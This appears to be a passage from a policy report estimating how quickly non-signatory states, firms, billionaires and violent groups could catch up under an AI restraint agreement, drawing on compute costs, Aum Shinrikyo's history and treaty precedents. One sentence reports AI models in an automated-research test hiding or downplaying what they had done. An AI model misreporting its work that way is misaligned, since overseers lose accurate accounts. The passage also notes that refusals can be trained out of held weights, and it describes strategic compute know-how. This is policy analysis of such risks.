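If the leaders stopped, Chinese laboratories would have no newly tested methods to borrow and no stronger model to distil every few months, and they would have to find out for themselves which methods fail. That would probably slow their progress beyond the frozen frontier. It would do much less to stop them from reaching that frontier, because they could still copy the frozen models for as long as signatories sold access to them. An outsider could collect answers for years without the frontier moving further ahead.

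The MIRI draft would leave outsiders with one fixed set of models to copy, while under Plan A the ceiling keeps rising, so each new model at the licensed sites would be another to distil or steal. Signatories could respond by selling outsiders only weaker models, but that would give the middle powers more reason to build their own.

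## Assess wealthy individuals and fringe groups

A billionaire who could pay for a laboratory and a violent group with little money would threaten a restraint agreement in different ways, though warnings about small outsiders often treat them alike. The billionaire could train a new model if someone sold them the chips. The group would have to use a model that others had trained, and anyone can already download a good one.

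| | Wealthy individual | Small violent group |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Up to hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly in shares | Usually thousands to a few million dollars |
| Chips | Large orders, from suppliers who know the buyer | Gaming cards, or chips rented by the hour |
| Recruits | Experienced engineers, attracted by high pay | Mostly believers, few with relevant experience |
| Secrecy | Unnecessary where the project is legal, and very hard at full size where it isn't | Essential from the start |
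| Motive | Profit or fame, or fear that a rival will do it worse | Revenge, revolution or the end of the world |

### What a private fortune buys

Epoch AI's *Methodology* prices a new AI data centre at $38 billion for each gigawatt its computers draw. Servers and networking account for $26 billion of that, and land, buildings and power supply for $12 billion. The table applies these prices to projects of different sizes and assumes chips as efficient as those at SpaceX's Colossus 2.

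| H100-equivalents | Power for the computers | Servers and network | Land, buildings and power supply | Total | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9 MW | $22 million | $10 million | $32 million | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 10,000 | 8.5 MW | $220 million | $100 million | $320 million | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 100,000 | 85 MW | $2.2 billion | $1.0 billion | $3.2 billion | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 290,000 | 247 MW | $6.4 billion | $3.0 billion | $9.4 billion | 10²⁷ |
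| 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $24.6 billion | $11.4 billion | $36 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁷ |

The smallest project costs less than half as much as a new long-range private jet, yet in 100 days it could train a model with more than three times the compute the MIRI draft allows. The example run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs a $9.4 billion cluster, about a third less than the estimate based on the New Carlisle site, which uses different chips. These totals exclude staff, data and a second set of chips for experiments.

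The world had about 3,000 billionaires in 2025, but only about fifteen were worth more than $100 billion. For most of the others, the example cluster would cost more than their entire fortune. If the computing power needed keeps falling threefold a year, the same run will need a cluster costing about $345 million in three years, which nearly all of them could afford. Whether they could obtain the 10,000 chips would depend on how well signatories controlled sales.

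### How Elon Musk built so fast

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI, holds the speed record for building a large training cluster. In September 2024 Musk announced that its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, had 100,000 H100s online 122 days after work started. The company had chosen the site only in June, according to Fortune (2024). Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* gives the company's claim that it then doubled the cluster in roughly 92 more days. Epoch AI dates the doubled cluster to February 2025, five and a half months after the first, so the company's figure may leave out part of the work.

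Colossus 2 is a better test, because it is much bigger and outsiders have tracked its construction. Satellite images in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) show workers clearing land beside an existing building at the end of February 2025. Less than eight months later the site had about 278,000 H100-equivalents, at a cost of $9.1 billion. That is almost exactly the cluster in the example, and it could have finished a 10²⁷ FLOP run within a year of the first clearing work. By June 2026 the site was four times as large.

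Musk did not pay for this with his own money. SpaceX spent $7.72 billion on AI equipment and buildings in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. At that rate, $10 billion would last less than four months. SpaceX's AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025, and the company had $29.1 billion of debt by the end of March. Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Financials* describes the profits of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, as effectively subsidising xAI. SpaceX also sold shares to the public, in a flotation expected to be the largest ever, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

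Its dependence on lenders has grown since then. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs* reports a loan for chips that should arrive in the first half of 2027. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that the company now plans about 13 gigawatts of data centres for that year and has 3.6 gigawatts under construction. Epoch AI puts the typical price at $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power, so 13 gigawatts would cost about $390 billion. Lenders will lend that much only if they expect the data centres to earn money. Anthropic and the software company Cursor already use Colossus 2 alongside SpaceXAI, but neither could legally rent from a laboratory that had broken the agreement.

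xAI needed friendly officials as much as it needed credit. It put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi to power Colossus 2 quickly, and Epoch AI suggests it may have chosen that location to get approval sooner. Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, describes dozens of temporary turbines and the disputes over their permits and pollution. SpaceX's $74 billion plans for Texas and Arizona face two votes on 9 December, according to Occhino (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX is betting $74 billion on AI data centers*. If legal projects by one of the world's richest men can face this much local resistance, an illegal one would have little chance of getting a grid connection in a signatory country.

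DeepSeek is a closer example of a laboratory funded by one person's fortune. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, financed it from his hedge fund, which had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before American export controls began. Those chips have the computing power of roughly 3,000 H100s, which would cost about $100 million today. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on about 2,000 newer Nvidia chips and came within months of the frontier. Evidently, a billionaire with modest hardware and a very good team can get far by following the leaders. But Liang bought his chips openly, and his government was pleased with the result.

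Under a restraint agreement, a billionaire in a signatory country would lose the legal supplier, the lenders and the paying tenants. Construction would also be visible. Epoch AI identifies data centres from their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, and estimates that its public database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing power. It is more likely to miss sites below 100 megawatts, such as the table's 100,000-chip cluster, so inspectors would have to rely more on sales records for those.

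A rich individual would need a host government outside the agreement and would face the same chip shortage as any firm that moved there. Such a person would be most dangerous as a partner for a holdout state that had chips but lacked money or engineers.

Fear of AI would not necessarily stop a billionaire from building it. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in July he launched xAI. Someone who thinks the technology is deadly may still build it if they trust the people ahead of them even less than the technology. An agreement that also stopped those competitors would remove much of this motive. Billionaires also have homes, companies and families within reach of signatories' courts, so the threat of prosecution should deter most of them.

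### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had both a private fortune and an apocalyptic aim. Shoko Asahara founded it as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s, and by 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, according to *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* (Bleek). *Aum Shinrikyo* (Olson, 1999) reports that one of the cult's leaders put its wealth in 1995 at about $1.5 billion. That is roughly $3 billion in today's money, enough for a cluster of nearly 100,000 H100-equivalents. The money came from donations, expensive courses, restaurants and extortion. The cult also assembled and sold computers, and one of its leaders had worked on artificial intelligence for the Japanese space programme.

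Asahara had long predicted the end of the world. After his party lost badly in the 1990 parliamentary election, he decided to help bring it about, and the cult spent millions of dollars on chemical and biological weapons. Its chemists made sarin, a nerve agent. In June 1994 members killed seven people by releasing it in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of three judges who were about to rule on a case against the cult. In March 1995 they attacked five trains on the Tokyo subway. Olson counts 12 dead and nearly 1,000 people who needed hospital treatment.

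Aum had planned to make sarin by the tonne and built a plant to do it, but an accident in the summer of 1994 shut the plant down. The group also tried and failed to hire Russian weapons engineers. It rushed the subway attack to try to forestall a police raid.

The cult's biological programme achieved nothing, as far as anyone knows. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* reports ten failed attempts by the cult to use biological agents in a city. For *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a team led by the former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig interviewed former leaders of the cult to find out why the programme failed. Its head was a scientist trained in the wrong branch of biology, and he lacked hands-on experience with the organisms he was supposed to grow.

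The cult's organisation made this worse. About a dozen insiders carried out the attacks themselves, even driving the trucks. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), they often exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argues that a paranoid and sometimes violent group is ill suited to sound scientific judgement. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) reach a similar conclusion about Aum's nuclear and chemical efforts, blaming fantastical thinking, ideology and capricious leadership.

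Police pursued the cult very laxly, but even their occasional interventions set it back. In 1990 they arrested three leaders over a land fraud, without knowing that Aum had a weapons programme. Fearing a wider raid, Aum dismantled its weapons facilities, and it did not resume serious biological work until 1992.

Aum was only one cult, so its case can't show how every violent group would behave. Bleek points out that much of Aum's failure came from its own bungling, and a future group might be more competent. CNAS (2011) reported that Danzig compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which many chambers are harmless but some are loaded.

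### What carries over to software

Danzig's team thought tacit skill, the kind people learn by doing, mattered more for Aum's biology than for its chemistry, where a trained person could follow a recipe. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* cites scholars who disagree and think all scientific work depends on such skill. AI involves both kinds of work. Training a large model takes experience that few people have, but running a downloaded one is much more like following a recipe. Programmers also usually learn within minutes that something doesn't work, whereas Aum went on for years without recognising why its biological work was failing.

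AI agents could replace some of the specialists Aum failed to recruit, but they could also repeat its problem with false reports. In Epoch AI's October test of automated research, both models wrote accounts that hid or played down what they had done. A cult without experts would struggle to tell real progress from invented progress.

Recruits can also back out. In March 1995, just before the sarin attack, a member of Aum Shinrikyo who was sent to spray a toxin in the subway decided not to load it into the devices. An AI model that refuses to help might stop an attack in the same way, but a group that holds the weights can train the refusals out. A group using AI would also need fewer people, so fewer could go to the police.

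Small groups would still need materials and laboratory work to carry out a physical attack, however good the advice they get. Cyber attacks are the more immediate danger from these groups because a purely digital attack needs neither.

The record of biological attacks also suggests looking beyond cults. According to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, the only successful attack with a highly dangerous pathogen in that period was the 2001 anthrax letters. Investigators blamed an American biodefence researcher, who already had the skill and the material. The equivalent in AI would be a laboratory employee with access to an unreleased model, who could do more harm than a cult starting from nothing.

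### Frontier performance on a gaming card

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that one top gaming card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 scored 74 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions in July 2025. OpenAI's o1, a leading model that needed a data centre, had scored 75 percent seven months before.

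The true lag is probably longer. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice what public tests show. If the same holds for models that fit on a gaming card, their lag would be one to two years.

Claude Mythos Preview could build complete exploits in April 2026. Based on both ranges, a model with similar skills would run on a gaming card between late 2026 and spring 2028. The later part of that range seems more likely, because the skills for long hacking tasks may be harder to fit into a small model than those for exam questions.

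A group that didn't want to wait could rent the 35 H100s needed to hold Kimi K3 for about $105 an hour. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. The main advantage of owning the hardware is that no provider can notice the misuse and cut the group off.

None of this lets a small group train a frontier model. A gaming card that can run last year's best model would need thousands of years to train it from scratch. Only the kind of breakthrough Byrnes describes, where superintelligence needs very little hardware, would put such a group in the same position as a state.

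### Does catastrophe keep getting cheaper?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could hardly have banned such ordinary materials, and sooner or later someone would have used the bomb on a city.

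Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably prevent small groups from committing crimes or solve global problems together. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom doesn't claim to have proved the hypothesis, but he thinks nobody can be confident that it is false.

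Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, jokes about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. If the threshold started at 145, which about one person in 740 exceeds, it would fall to 135 after fifteen years, and about seven times as many people would exceed it. After thirty years, 35 times as many would.

A simple formula explains why the number of capable people matters so much. If N people are able to cause a catastrophe, and each has a probability q of trying and succeeding in a given year, the yearly risk is

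**risk = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ**

If q is one in a million, the yearly risk is 1 percent with 10,000 capable people and 63 percent with a million, even though almost everyone in both groups is harmless.

The argument holds only if the requirements fall for the whole attack, and the evidence for that is uneven. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen steeply, and hacking skills have spread within months. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI could guide a group like Aum through designing and spreading a pathogen, and notes that some models already beat experts on virology tests. But Aum's biologists failed at practical work and at judging their own results, which written tests don't measure. Yudkowsky's version also treats intelligence as the main obstacle, but Aum had many clever people, and its leaders wasted much of their ability.

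The formula also assumes that q stays the same as more people become capable. It might fall, because skilled people often have careers and families to lose, and because police watch more closely after a first attempt. By one estimate, biological attacks have made up only 0.02 percent of all terrorist attacks. But the risk would stay constant only if q fell as fast as N grew. The threat of dying in the disaster should restrain a government or a billionaire, but it would not deter an apocalyptic group, which might even be attracted by a warning that superintelligence could kill everyone.

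Defenders gain from better AI too, and they start with far more of it. They can test a new model before its public release and run thousands of copies to look for flaws. Hendrycks and his co-authors think attackers still have the advantage in biology, where a cure takes longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread, and against power grids and water systems, whose software may go unpatched for years. They consider frequently updated software such as Google's Chrome more resilient. GLM-5.3's failure against Chrome fits that view, but its success against Firefox suggests that frequent updates are not always enough.

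If a restraint agreement stopped the best AI models from improving, defenders could spend years preparing for attacks that use models they already understand. But small groups would catch up with the defenders' own models, so the defenders' advantage would come to depend on having more chips and earlier warning. That may be enough against hackers, but it would not be enough against a superintelligence, because the agreement would forbid defenders from having one of their own. They would have to stop any project to build one before it succeeded.

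## Estimate how long each outsider would need

An outsider that trains its own model has to decide when to start. Better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability, so an outsider with a small cluster can finish much sooner by waiting four years and then training for eleven months than by starting today. The simplest way to estimate catch-up time is to work out the best moment to start.

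### Start now or wait

Suppose the dangerous capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP today, the outsider's hardware never changes, and it uses the best methods available on the day it starts. Let D be the number of years the run would take if it started now, r the factor by which the requirement falls each year, and s the number of years the outsider waits. Then

**time to finish = s + D ÷ rˢ**

Another day of waiting is worthwhile as long as it shortens the run by more than a day. That stops being true once the run has shrunk to 1 ÷ ln r years, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the requirement falls threefold a year, this is 0.91 years, or about 11 months, however many chips the outsider has. An outsider whose run would already be shorter than that should start at once and will finish in D years. For everyone else,

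**shortest time = (1 + ln(D × ln r)) ÷ ln r**

An outsider with 1,000 H100-equivalents, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could perform about 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year, so a run that started today would last 79 years. The outsider would finish soonest by waiting just over four years before starting. By then the compute required would have fallen 87-fold and the run would take 11 months, for a total of 5.0 years including the wait.

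The table repeats this calculation for other outsiders. The network performs 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, roughly a third of Folding@home's peak speed and about a dozen times the average speed of the Covenant-72B run.

| Hardware | Years if started today | Shortest time, 1.5-fold yearly fall | Threefold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 20,000 H100-equivalents | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
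| Network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second | 35 | 9.0 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 79 | 11 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| 16 H100-equivalents | 5,000 | 21 | 8.7 | 4.5 |

Limits on chips delay outsiders much longer if algorithmic progress is slow. If the compute needed to build a dangerous AI falls threefold each year, halving the chip stock of an outsider that already has to wait adds only about seven and a half months, and cutting it to a tenth adds 2.1 years. If the compute needed falls 1.5-fold each year, those delays grow to 1.7 and 5.7 years.

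The 1.5-fold column is slower than the planning range of twofold to fivefold, but a long halt could make it realistic. Replying to comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of Plan A's authors imagined a secret project with 100,000 chips that improves its algorithms tenfold to a hundredfold over a decade while everyone else has stopped, or 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold a year. Astral Codex Ten warns that agreements that rely on inspection will fail once dangerous AI can be trained on academic-grade hardware, because anyone could hide a few scattered machines. Sixteen H100s are about that much hardware, and on these figures they would complete the run in about nine years at a threefold yearly fall and in 21 at 1.5-fold.

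These times are lower bounds for an outsider that trains from scratch on a fixed set of chips. They cover only the final training run. If experiments and failed attempts doubled the computing power needed, the outsider with 100,000 chips would take 1.4 years instead of 0.8 at a threefold fall, and each smaller outsider would need another seven and a half months. The calculation assumes that the outsider starts with a finished data centre, good data and an experienced team, and that its chips run for months or years at 40 percent utilisation, which a network of volunteers would struggle to achieve. It also assumes that every improvement reaches the outsider immediately and works as well on its small cluster as on a large one, which experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give reason to doubt.

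An outsider that kept buying chips could finish sooner. If the outsider with 1,000 chips doubled its stock every year until training began, the threefold case would take 3.3 years instead of 5.0. Starting from a downloaded model would also save time.

### An outsider that copies the leader

Catching up also takes research, and an outsider can copy much of that from whoever is ahead. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that does both. He measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI systems automate software engineering, to 1, where they outperform human scientists in every field. Each month the follower moves up the scale by

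**own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)**

Own research is the progress the follower would make if it learned nothing from the leader. Gan calculates it by multiplying the follower's initial speed by the growth in its research capacity and by the help it gets from its own AI systems. He assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research needs four times the computing power to go twice as fast, so research capacity doubles every year. The help from AI rises tenfold between 0 and 1.

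The rest of the formula is diffusion, meaning whatever the follower learns from the leader. Each month diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap, and Gan sets δ at 10.6 percent. The follower has less to copy as it catches up, and nothing once it has drawn level.

Suppose the follower starts at five units of progress a month, four from copying and one from its own work. If the leader stops, then by the time the gap has halved, copying supplies only two units and the follower is down to three. Over the last stretch it moves at little more than one. A leader that stops therefore stays ahead for longer than its original lead. With constant speeds,

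**catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ**

where u is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader stops.

Gan assumes that a follower six months behind would take 12 months to catch a halted leader. He takes both figures from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation published in August 2026. From these inputs, his model implies that diffusion, or copying, must supply 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. That share depends heavily on the assumed lead. In the constant-speed version of the model, if catching up takes 12 months, the share is 94 percent for a four-month lead but only 58 percent for an eight-month lead. Gan says that his inputs are illustrative and that nobody has measured the diffusion share directly.

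The model is more useful for showing what happens as the two sides become more alike. In the table, the follower is still six months behind but has more computing power and less to copy. Gan gives the strength of the follower's own research relative to the leader's, and the first column converts this into computing power using his square-root rule. The last two columns apply to a state that joins an agreement, stops for one or two years while its computing power keeps growing, and then breaks away.

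| Follower's research computing power, as a share of the leader's | Initial progress from copying | Months to catch up, starting at once | Starting after 12 months | Starting after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| About 7% | 61% | 9.1 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| About 18% | 41% | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 0 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 100% | 0 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

A follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power would catch up in 4.4 months, because it would have more chips than the leader had at the same stage. Catch-up times also shrink during a pause, even though neither side's models improve. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo said that if Plan A collapsed, developers might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times the computing power they would otherwise have had. Gan uses the shrinking catch-up times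 to model how long two rivals would keep an agreement, but that part of the work concerns signatories that cheat, not outsiders.

### What this implies for China and smaller holdouts

China has about 14 percent of the American stock of AI chips, compared with 1.7 percent for the follower in Gan's main example. If both countries used the same share of their chips for research, China would fall between the second and third rows of the table and catch up in about eight months.

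That is a little longer than the six months that Scher and colleagues expect, and the difference depends on whether copying slows as the gap closes. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress. If he is right, Chinese laboratories would struggle to close the last of the gap, and 12 months is plausible. But the assumption that copying closes a fixed share of the gap each month is only a convenient simplification, and distillation or theft could close it faster. Six to twelve months seems a fair range for China, with three months as the bad case if its lag is as short as the tests most favourable to it suggest.

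For a follower that can't copy at all, Gan gives an exact formula. With his growth rate, and with L for the lag in months and k for the follower's research capacity relative to the leader's, it becomes

**months to catch up = 17.3 × ln(1 + (1 − 2^(−L/12)) ÷ k)**

A broad treaty might leave 360,000 H100-equivalents uncovered. A single holdout with that many chips could start about six months behind by downloading the best released model. Its chips equal 2.5 percent of the American total, so k is the square root of 0.025, or 0.16, and the formula gives 18 months. This assumes that the holdout's stock doubles every six months, but signatories could prevent that growth. If the holdout got no new chips, the estimate would be 32 months with the other assumptions unchanged.

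Comparing the holdout with the entire United States may understate its strength, however, because one company can set the frontier. The holdout would need about 11 months without any new chips if measured against OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents alone. A range of one to three years covers these cases, and Scher and colleagues' estimate of a couple of years for the next developer after China falls in the middle.

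Gan's main follower has nobody left to copy once it passes the frozen frontier, and it then moves at only 13 percent of the speed the leader would have reached at the same capability and date. Gan assumes that a leader at full speed would need 18 months to get from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human scientists. His equation then gives the follower about three more years after it catches up. China, with more chips, would need about two years if its computing power kept doubling every six months, but about seven if it stayed at today's level. A supply embargo would therefore do far more to keep China from going beyond the frontier than to keep it from catching up. These times come from an illustrative model, and all of them are too long if AI speeds up research more than tenfold.

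### Plan A's hidden project

Plan A models a project that a government hides from inspectors. In its scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and about half are used for AI research. The hidden project has about 500,000, fewer than the 660,000 that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had taken into China by the end of 2025.

A reader of the announcement worked out from the scenario that this hidden project would match top human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence a year later. The reader asked why it would need more than ten years for work that the leading developers would have finished in about one. The AI Futures Project replied that computing power largely determines the speed of research, and the project has very little of it. Some algorithms would still leak to the project. This is a main reason why Plan A is designed to get most of its progress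 from bigger training runs, which a secret laboratory couldn't copy without the data centres to run them.

Gan's square-root rule gives a rough check on this answer. The hidden project has 0.5 percent as many chips as the rest of the world uses for AI research, so it would work at about 7 percent of the speed. It would need 14 years to make a year's progress, or somewhat less with help from leaked methods. Astral Codex Ten also reports an estimate of more than a decade, but for a government that hides 1.5 percent of its computing power. If that share applied to the whole world's stock in 2029, it would be 3 million chips, six times as many as in the scenario, and the rule would give just under six years instead of 14. The estimate of a decade therefore depends on inspectors finding most of the chips that Plan A's target would allow them to miss.

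Chips also wear out. A commenter on the announcement believed that most would fail after about five years. Even if only 10 percent of the remaining chips failed each year, a project that couldn't replace them would have about 174,000 of its 500,000 chips left after ten years.

The authors don't claim much certainty. They think inspectors would very likely find a project of this size, but they are less sure of that than of the improved verification they expect by 2040. They are even more doubtful about a complete shutdown of AI development. The author who described the case of the 100,000 hidden chips thought that by 2040 the project might be a few years from automating AI research, and might reach superintelligence a few years after that, but wrote that the outcome was not "obvious either way".

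### What changes when the project is in the open

A holdout with 500,000 chips would probably move faster than Plan A's hidden project, which has to limit its electricity use, its staff and its contact with suppliers. The holdout can put everything in one efficient data centre and order spare parts. It can also borrow from other governments or sell its services to pay for more hardware.

But few outsiders would have that many chips. Under Plan A's chip controls, a holdout in 2029 might have only those it bought before the agreement. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the transparent ones. That is reassuring only while the transparent projects are still advancing. In the scenario, they stop from about 2035 to 2040, which would give an outsider three years behind time to catch up.

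Plan A would help an outsider catch up, because companies would publish nearly everything about how they train their models and an outsider could read it as easily as a signatory. Plan A accepts this because it aims for other countries and companies to reach the frontier, so that no small group has a monopoly. Under Plan A, an outsider that catches up is dangerous mainly if it then continues past the ceiling. The MIRI draft restricts the spread of methods, so outsiders would have to discover more for themselves.

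### Estimates by kind of outsider

The table assumes that signatories stop when AI research is about to become automated, and that a model able to automate it takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today. The estimates for China and the rich holdout come from Gan's model and the measured lags. The others are minimum times from the start-or-wait calculation, with the compute requirement falling between 1.5-fold and threefold a year. The relocated firm's times include 4 to 12 months of construction if it has 100,000 chips. The last column gives the further time needed to build AI that outperforms the best human scientists, which is still short of superintelligence.

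| Outsider | Serious help with cyber attacks | Automated research | Further time to AI above the best scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Now | 6–12 months, or 3 in the bad case | 2–7 years |
| Rich holdout with 360,000 chips | Now | 1–3 years | 2 years with rapid chip growth, up to 17 without |
| Sanctioned state with 10,000 chips | Now | At least 3–5 years | Out of reach without more chips |
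| Relocated firm with 20,000 to 100,000 chips | Now | At least 1–4 years | Depends on the host's chips |
| Open collective at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second | Now | At least 4–9 years, less if it grows quickly | Out of reach at this size |
| Wealthy individual with 1,000 chips | Now | At least 5–11 years | Out of reach at this size |
| Small violent group with 16 chips | Now, on rented hardware | At least 9–21 years | Out of reach |

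Released models already give everyone in the table serious help with cyber attacks. The table leaves out biological attacks, for which no comparable figure exists.

The computing power that automated research requires, and how fast that requirement falls, matter most for the smaller outsiders. If the requirement today is actually 10²⁸ FLOP, the firm with 100,000 chips needs more than 0.8 years for its run. It needs 2.9 years if the requirement falls threefold each year, and 5.3 years if it falls 1.5-fold. If a new method cut the requirement a thousandfold overnight, the owner of 1,000 chips could finish in a month.

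The time China and the rich holdout need depends more on what they can copy. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the 12 months by about three, so better secrecy gives signatories only a little extra time. Theft would have a far larger effect. With 10,000 H100s, a sanctioned state could hold about 285 copies of a stolen model the size of Kimi K3. If that model could automate research, the state would need only as long as the theft took, instead of three to five years.

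Access to more chips matters most after outsiders have caught up. Over six or twelve months, a country's speed depends mostly on the chips it already has. Over several years, new supplies cut the time China would need from seven years to two, and the time the rich holdout would need from 17 years to two.

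## Choose measures to draw outsiders in or hold them back

Signatories can make membership attractive, penalise those who stay outside, withhold hardware and expertise, and, as a last resort, disable a data centre. Each measure works on some outsiders but has little effect on others, and most of the mild ones have to start well before a dangerous project does.

### Offers that make joining worthwhile

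MIRI wants members to have access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, and poorer countries to get technical help. Monitoring would cost small states more relative to their economies, and few of them have substantial intelligence services, so the founders would do most of the early monitoring. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, only members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, pay into the regular budget.

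Giving outsiders computing power would be fairly cheap. At $3 per chip-hour, 100,000 H100s cost about $2.6 billion a year, roughly 5 percent of what OpenAI has committed to computing power for 2026. Deciding where to put the chips is harder. A government that rents time on chips in another country can't seize them, but it still depends on a foreign supplier, and the middle powers already complain about that. Putting the chips on its own soil would address the complaint, but the government could then misuse them, as India did when it used a Canadian reactor to make plutonium for its first nuclear test. Small national sites might be a reasonable compromise, because a host that seized 29,000 H100s would need almost three years to complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run with today's methods.

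These offers suit middle powers that mainly want good AI models. They would appeal much less to North Korea, and not at all to an apocalyptic cult. Offers could also be made to individual researchers. MIRI proposes paying former AI developers to work in safer fields, which would also make it more expensive for a holdout to hire them. The precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which has helped keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work since 1994. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, so paying each of them $1 million a year would cost $5 billion a year.

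### Trade bans and minimum membership

The best-known treaty to use trade against outsiders is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Article 4 required members to stop importing these chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993 they also had to stop exporting to non-members, and they banned imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it obeyed the treaty's limits. South Korea, a large exporter of such products, joined in 1992, probably in part to keep its markets. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

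Trade bans were only one reason countries joined the ozone treaty. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and China and India joined only after richer members had set up a fund to help with the cost. Substitutes for the chemicals also turned out to be cheaper than many firms had feared. A country might accept a good deal of lost trade to stay outside an AI agreement if it hoped to gain military supremacy, whereas staying outside the ozone treaty offered little except cheap refrigerants.

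MIRI proposes a similar ban on importing AI services from non-members. This would hurt a relocated firm that needed foreign customers, and it would protect members' firms from competitors that spend less on safety. It would not affect a government that builds AI for its own army, or a collective that gives its models away. It would also be hard to apply to goods that an outsider's AI helped design. The ozone treaty's members considered banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, and decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible. A computer program or a new drug may show even less trace of the AI that helped design it.

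A minimum-participation clause protects early signers from holding back alone. The Montreal Protocol took effect only after ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a much stricter clause, which requires ratification by all 44 states it names. Some never ratified it, so the treaty is still not in force.

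An AI agreement could take effect once its members hold a minimum share of the world's AI chips. On figures for the end of 2025, the United States, China and their close allies would together hold 91 percent, or 81 percent without China. A minimum of 85 percent would therefore let this group start the agreement with China but not without it. Only the United States could block the agreement by itself, because the other countries could together make up for any other refusal. The members would first have to agree on the chip count, and estimates of China's stock alone differ by hundreds of thousands of chips.

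### Withholding chips and help

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues normally allows members to sell AI chips to one another. By default, it bars sales to non-members of both chips and the equipment for making them. Even between members, a sale of that equipment needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, because a factory could keep supplying a state with chips for years after that state left the agreement.

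The draft also requires permission to sell non-members any other chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better. Manufacturers have used that process since about 2011, so the rule would cover the processors in phones, laptops and many cars. It would put great pressure on a middle power but also hurt millions of people who have nothing to do with AI, so signatories would do better to keep it as a threat. Non-members could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would check what the chips were used for. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end these rentals too if necessary, though they would lose a useful way to see what outsiders are working on.

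Article VIII also bars members from funding, hosting, teaching, publishing or equipping prohibited research. MIRI wants these duties to apply to members' citizens abroad, so a researcher who moved to a holdout state would risk arrest. The rule also covers a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third, and each state is answerable for its part. ByteDance's arrangement in Norway involved five countries, and this rule would have made all five responsible.

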